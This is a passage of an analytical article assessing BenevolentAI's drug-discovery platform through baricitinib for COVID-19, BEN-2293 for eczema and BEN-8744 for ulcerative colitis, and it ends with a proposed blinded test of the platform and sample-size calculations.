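BenevolentAI's best-known success is baricitinib, a pill that Eli Lilly already sold for rheumatoid arthritis. In February 2020, after a 48-hour search, BenevolentAI's researchers publicly recommended it as a treatment for COVID-19.

Smith and colleagues describe a search that began with 556 human proteins the knowledge graph linked to the virus. Software grouped the proteins by which ones act on each other. The scientists then revised this network three times, using literature searches they chose themselves. One small cluster of proteins suggested that the virus might enter cells through clathrin-mediated endocytosis, in which a cell wraps part of its outer membrane around something and pulls it inside. A drug that blocked this process might keep the virus out.

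The team searched the graph for approved drugs that block both proteins in this process and the signals that cause inflammation, and found 16. Nine bound too weakly to the enzymes involved in viral entry. The scientists chose baricitinib from the other seven mainly by estimating whether a normal dose would put enough of the drug in the blood to have both effects.

The software quickly did the tedious part of this work, but the scientists decided what to look for and rejected 15 of the 16 drugs. Researchers had also reported four years earlier, in 2016, that baricitinib strongly inhibits AAK1, one of the enzymes involved in viral entry, according to *Recent progress in discovery of novel AAK1 inhibitors*. The graph helped the team connect that key fact to a new disease.

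Three large trials compared baricitinib with a placebo or with usual care.

| Trial | Patients | What baricitinib was added to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTT-2 | 1,033 | The antiviral drug remdesivir | Median recovery in 7 days instead of 8; no significant difference in deaths |
| COV-BARRIER | 1,525 | Usual care, including steroids for about 80% of patients | Missed its main goal of preventing the disease from getting worse; 8.1% of patients died within 28 days, compared with 13.1% on placebo |
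| RECOVERY | 8,156 | Usual care | 13% reduction in deaths within 28 days |

The ACTT-2 figures come from *Janus Kinase Inhibitors and Coronavirus Disease (COVID)-19*, which adds that the trial was too small to detect a difference in deaths. Smith and colleagues reported a 35% reduction in deaths in that trial without mentioning that it wasn't statistically significant. Recovery time improved most in the 216 patients who needed high-flow oxygen or a breathing mask, falling from a median of 18 days to 10. Among the 223 who were also taking steroids, baricitinib made no difference to recovery time (*SARS-CoV-2 and Coronavirus Disease Mitigation*).

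COV-BARRIER, which the manufacturer sponsored, is hard to interpret because it missed its main goal but found a large reduction in deaths, as *Efficacy and safety of baricitinib in hospitalized adults with severe or critical* notes. The RECOVERY result, which *Antivirals in COVID-19* summarises, makes the effect on deaths much more credible, but suggests that COV-BARRIER overestimated it. In a fourth trial, ACTT-4, baricitinib did about as well as the cheap steroid dexamethasone at keeping patients alive and off ventilators, with fewer side effects.

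American regulators authorised baricitinib for emergency use in November 2020, in combination with remdesivir. They fully approved it in May 2022 for hospitalised adults who need oxygen or more intensive help with breathing. According to *Therapeutic implications of current Janus kinase inhibitors as anti-COVID agents*, it was the first drug approved for COVID-19 that works by calming the immune system.

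BenevolentAI publicly made a correct prediction about baricitinib before any of the trials, and the drug later saved lives. It is less clear that the drug works for the reason the team gave. *Two Years into the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that in monkeys infected with the virus, baricitinib reduced lung inflammation and damage but did not lower the amount of virus in the lungs, nose or throat. It blocked the virus in lab-grown miniature livers, but not in two other kinds of cell. Smith and colleagues suspected that an antiviral effect explains why baricitinib helped patients who were already taking steroids, but a second anti-inflammatory drug that works differently from steroids could have helped them without an antiviral effect.

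If the benefit comes entirely from reducing inflammation, the most original part of the prediction was wrong. Baricitinib was already known to be an anti-inflammatory drug, and doctors might well have tried it for that reason alone.

Many other groups also used computers to look for COVID-19 drugs in 2020. Smith and colleagues mention one group that used a knowledge graph to list 41 approved drugs, including steroids, which worked, and hydroxychloroquine, which generally didn't. With so many predictions, some were bound to succeed. BenevolentAI deserves more credit than a group with a long list because it recommended one drug and gave detailed reasons.

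The baricitinib work provides little evidence about the third IPF target. BenevolentAI was looking for an existing drug, with a known target and known side effects, and could expect trial results within months. Smith and colleagues wrote that the approach wasn't typical of how the company searches for new drugs. Both kinds of work used the knowledge graph, but the published account of baricitinib doesn't involve the models that rank genes as new targets.

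### BEN-2293

BEN-2293 was a closer match to the IPF work because BenevolentAI had developed a new drug from a target. It was an ointment for atopic dermatitis, the most common form of eczema, and blocked three related receptors, TrkA, TrkB and TrkC. The company hoped it would relieve both itch and inflammation.

The trial had two parts, according to the EU Clinical Trials Register (2023). Part A tested several doses for safety in 32 patients. BenevolentAI saw what it called a "trend" towards a useful effect and went on to part B, according to Fierce Biotech's *BenevolentAI, cruel R&D*. In part B, 91 adults with mild or moderate eczema applied an ointment twice a day for 28 days. For 49 of them the ointment contained 1% BEN-2293, and for the other 42 it contained no drug. Neither the patients nor the investigators knew who had received the drug, and 80 patients completed the study.

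On 5 April, BenevolentAI (2023) announced that the drug was safe but had not significantly improved itch or eczema severity. The company could report that the trial had "successfully met" its primary endpoint because that endpoint was safety. But the company had also made the trial large enough to detect an improvement in both symptoms, so it was a proper test of whether the drug worked.

The company pointed to a more hopeful result in patients whose eczema covered more than 20% of their skin, but this is weak evidence. The company seems to have chosen the 20% cutoff by using a statistical trend across all the patients to estimate where a benefit should begin. The p-values were between 0.02 and 0.05, and the company didn't state in its announcement how many other analyses it had tried. If a drug does nothing, ten independent analyses have a 40% chance of producing at least one p-value below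 0.05. By late 2025, the review *From Pathways to Patients in Atopic Dermatitis* found no published trial of BEN-2293 and concluded that its development had probably stopped.

There are at least three possible reasons for the failure.

The case for TrkA was reasonable. TrkA responds to nerve growth factor, a protein that is unusually abundant in the skin and blood of people with eczema, and patients' skin cells also carry more TrkA than normal (*Involvement of Neuro-Immune Interactions in Pruritus With Special Focus on Receptor Expressions*). But both increases could result from inflamed, scratched skin, just as the high levels of IL-33 in IPF may result from scarring.

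**The molecule.** BEN-2293 may not have blocked the receptors strongly enough, or for long enough between applications.

The ointment may not have carried enough of the drug through the skin to the nerves and immune cells. The good safety results don't show that it did, since patients would also tolerate an ointment that hardly penetrated. If people with more extensive eczema did benefit, it could be because they applied the drug to more skin and absorbed more of it, but this is speculation.

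Skin samples could have helped to separate these explanations. If the eczema was no better even though the receptors were inactive in treated skin, the most likely explanation would be that the target was wrong. If the receptors were still active, the trial would provide little evidence about the target. BenevolentAI's announcement included no such measurements, so the trial can't show whether the choice of target was wrong.

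Even if it was wrong, one failure is only modest evidence against the platform, because about two-thirds of drugs fail in phase II. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that BenevolentAI's drugs succeed in phase II at the usual rate of 34% or at double that rate. A failure has a 66% chance in the first case and a 32% chance in the second. After one failure, the probability that the platform doubles the success rate therefore falls from 50% to:

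0.32 ÷ (0.32 + 0.66) ≈ 33%

That is a noticeable drop, but still far from a refutation.

### BEN-8744

BEN-8744 blocks PDE10 and is meant to treat ulcerative colitis. It should be a better test of the search for novel targets than BEN-2293, because BenevolentAI (2022) presented PDE10 as a target that its platform had found and that nobody had linked to the disease. BEN-2293 was less original. The company hoped it would be the "best" drug of its type, while it hoped BEN-8744 would be the first.

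The first trial took place in London between July 2023 and March 2024. Seventy-six healthy volunteers took part, out of a planned maximum of 108 (ISRCTN, 2023). Some took a single dose, some took the drug with and without food, and others were due to take it for 14 days. Within a week of the trial's end, BenevolentAI (2024) announced that the results were positive, with no serious adverse events at any dose.

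The brain was the main safety concern, because PDE10 is abundant there. BenevolentAI described BEN-8744 as "peripherally-restricted", meaning it mostly stays out of the brain. But according to the registry entry, the drug "enters the brain", which is why the researchers excluded volunteers with a history of suicidal thoughts. BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'BEN-8744'* reports that the volunteers had no side effects linked to the central nervous system.

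The trial provided no evidence that blocking PDE10 helps people with ulcerative colitis, since none of the volunteers had the disease. pharmaphorum's *Mulvany hits the reset button at BenevolentAI* could give a different impression, because it referred to "encouraging clinical data" for the drug "in ulcerative colitis".

BenevolentAI had planned to start a phase II trial next, but there is no sign that it has done so. The latest change to the registry entry, in April 2026, added basic results from the first trial and updated the contact details. The delay may have nothing to do with the drug, since BenevolentAI was short of money in 2024 and planned to hand its drugs to partners sooner. As of late 2026, the most original target BenevolentAI has named remains untested in patients.

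### What a fair test would look like

The public record contains one success with an old drug, one failure with a new drug, and one drug that hasn't yet undergone the important test. A larger and better-designed experiment could show much more about the AI. In *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing*, a review of AI methods for finding new uses for existing drugs, Hazra and Anandaram (2026) found that researchers too often rely on internal validation, and argued that a high computer ranking isn't evidence that a treatment works. Their argument also applies to AI rankings of new targets.

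A fair test of the platform for IPF could have four parts.

Before any experiments, BenevolentAI could record its chosen genes, whether a drug should raise or lower the activity of each, and what result would count as a failure. To keep the names secret, it could publish only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the list that would change if anyone altered a single letter. When the company later released the list, anyone could check it against the code. Recording all this in advance would also make it harder to blame the molecule or its delivery after every failure.

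For comparison, a separate team of IPF experts would choose the same number of genes without the platform, using the same data, including AstraZeneca's, and the same amount of time. Both teams would have to follow the same rule about novelty, because otherwise one could fill its list with safe, familiar genes. A third list, of genes picked at random, would show how often genes pass the laboratory tests by chance.

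To blind the experiments, someone outside both teams would mix the lists and label each gene with a code, so that the scientists running the tests and measuring the scarring wouldn't know which list a gene came from. A gene on both lists would need only one test and would count for both teams.

**A full count.** The companies would publish how many genes from each list passed and failed, even if they kept the names secret.

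### How many targets it would take

Suppose the experts' targets succeed at a rate p₁ and the platform's at a rate p₂. A standard approximation gives the number of targets needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the two groups are really equal. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

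For example, if 10% of the experts' genes and 20% of the platform's genes pass the laboratory tests, the part in square brackets is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.25. The difference squared is 0.01, so n = 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01 = 196 genes in each group.

The table repeats the calculation for later stages, using the historical success rates from the previous section. The 10% in the first row is invented.

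| What counts as success | Usual rate | Doubled rate | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the laboratory tests | 10% | 20% | 196 genes |
| Succeeding in phase II | 34% | 68% | 30 drugs, from about 160 targets |
| Becoming an approved medicine | 4.1% | 8.2% | About 535 targets |

The phase II test needs only 30 drugs because the difference between 34% and 68% is so large. But most targets never reach phase II, so each team would have to start with about 160 and wait more than nine years. No company would start 320 IPF projects for this, so the test would require pooling results from many companies and diseases.

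AstraZeneca's seven selections are far too few to show whether the platform improves a target's odds of leading to an approved drug. If the platform makes no difference to the usual odds, there is a 75% chance that none of the seven leads to one. If it doubles the odds, the chance is still 55%. Complete failure would therefore be weak evidence against the platform, and one approved drug would be only modest evidence in its favour.

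The laboratory version is much more practical, because it would need about 400 genes, which AstraZeneca's existing CRISPR system could handle. But the result would only show whether the platform is better at finding genes that affect scarring in a dish.
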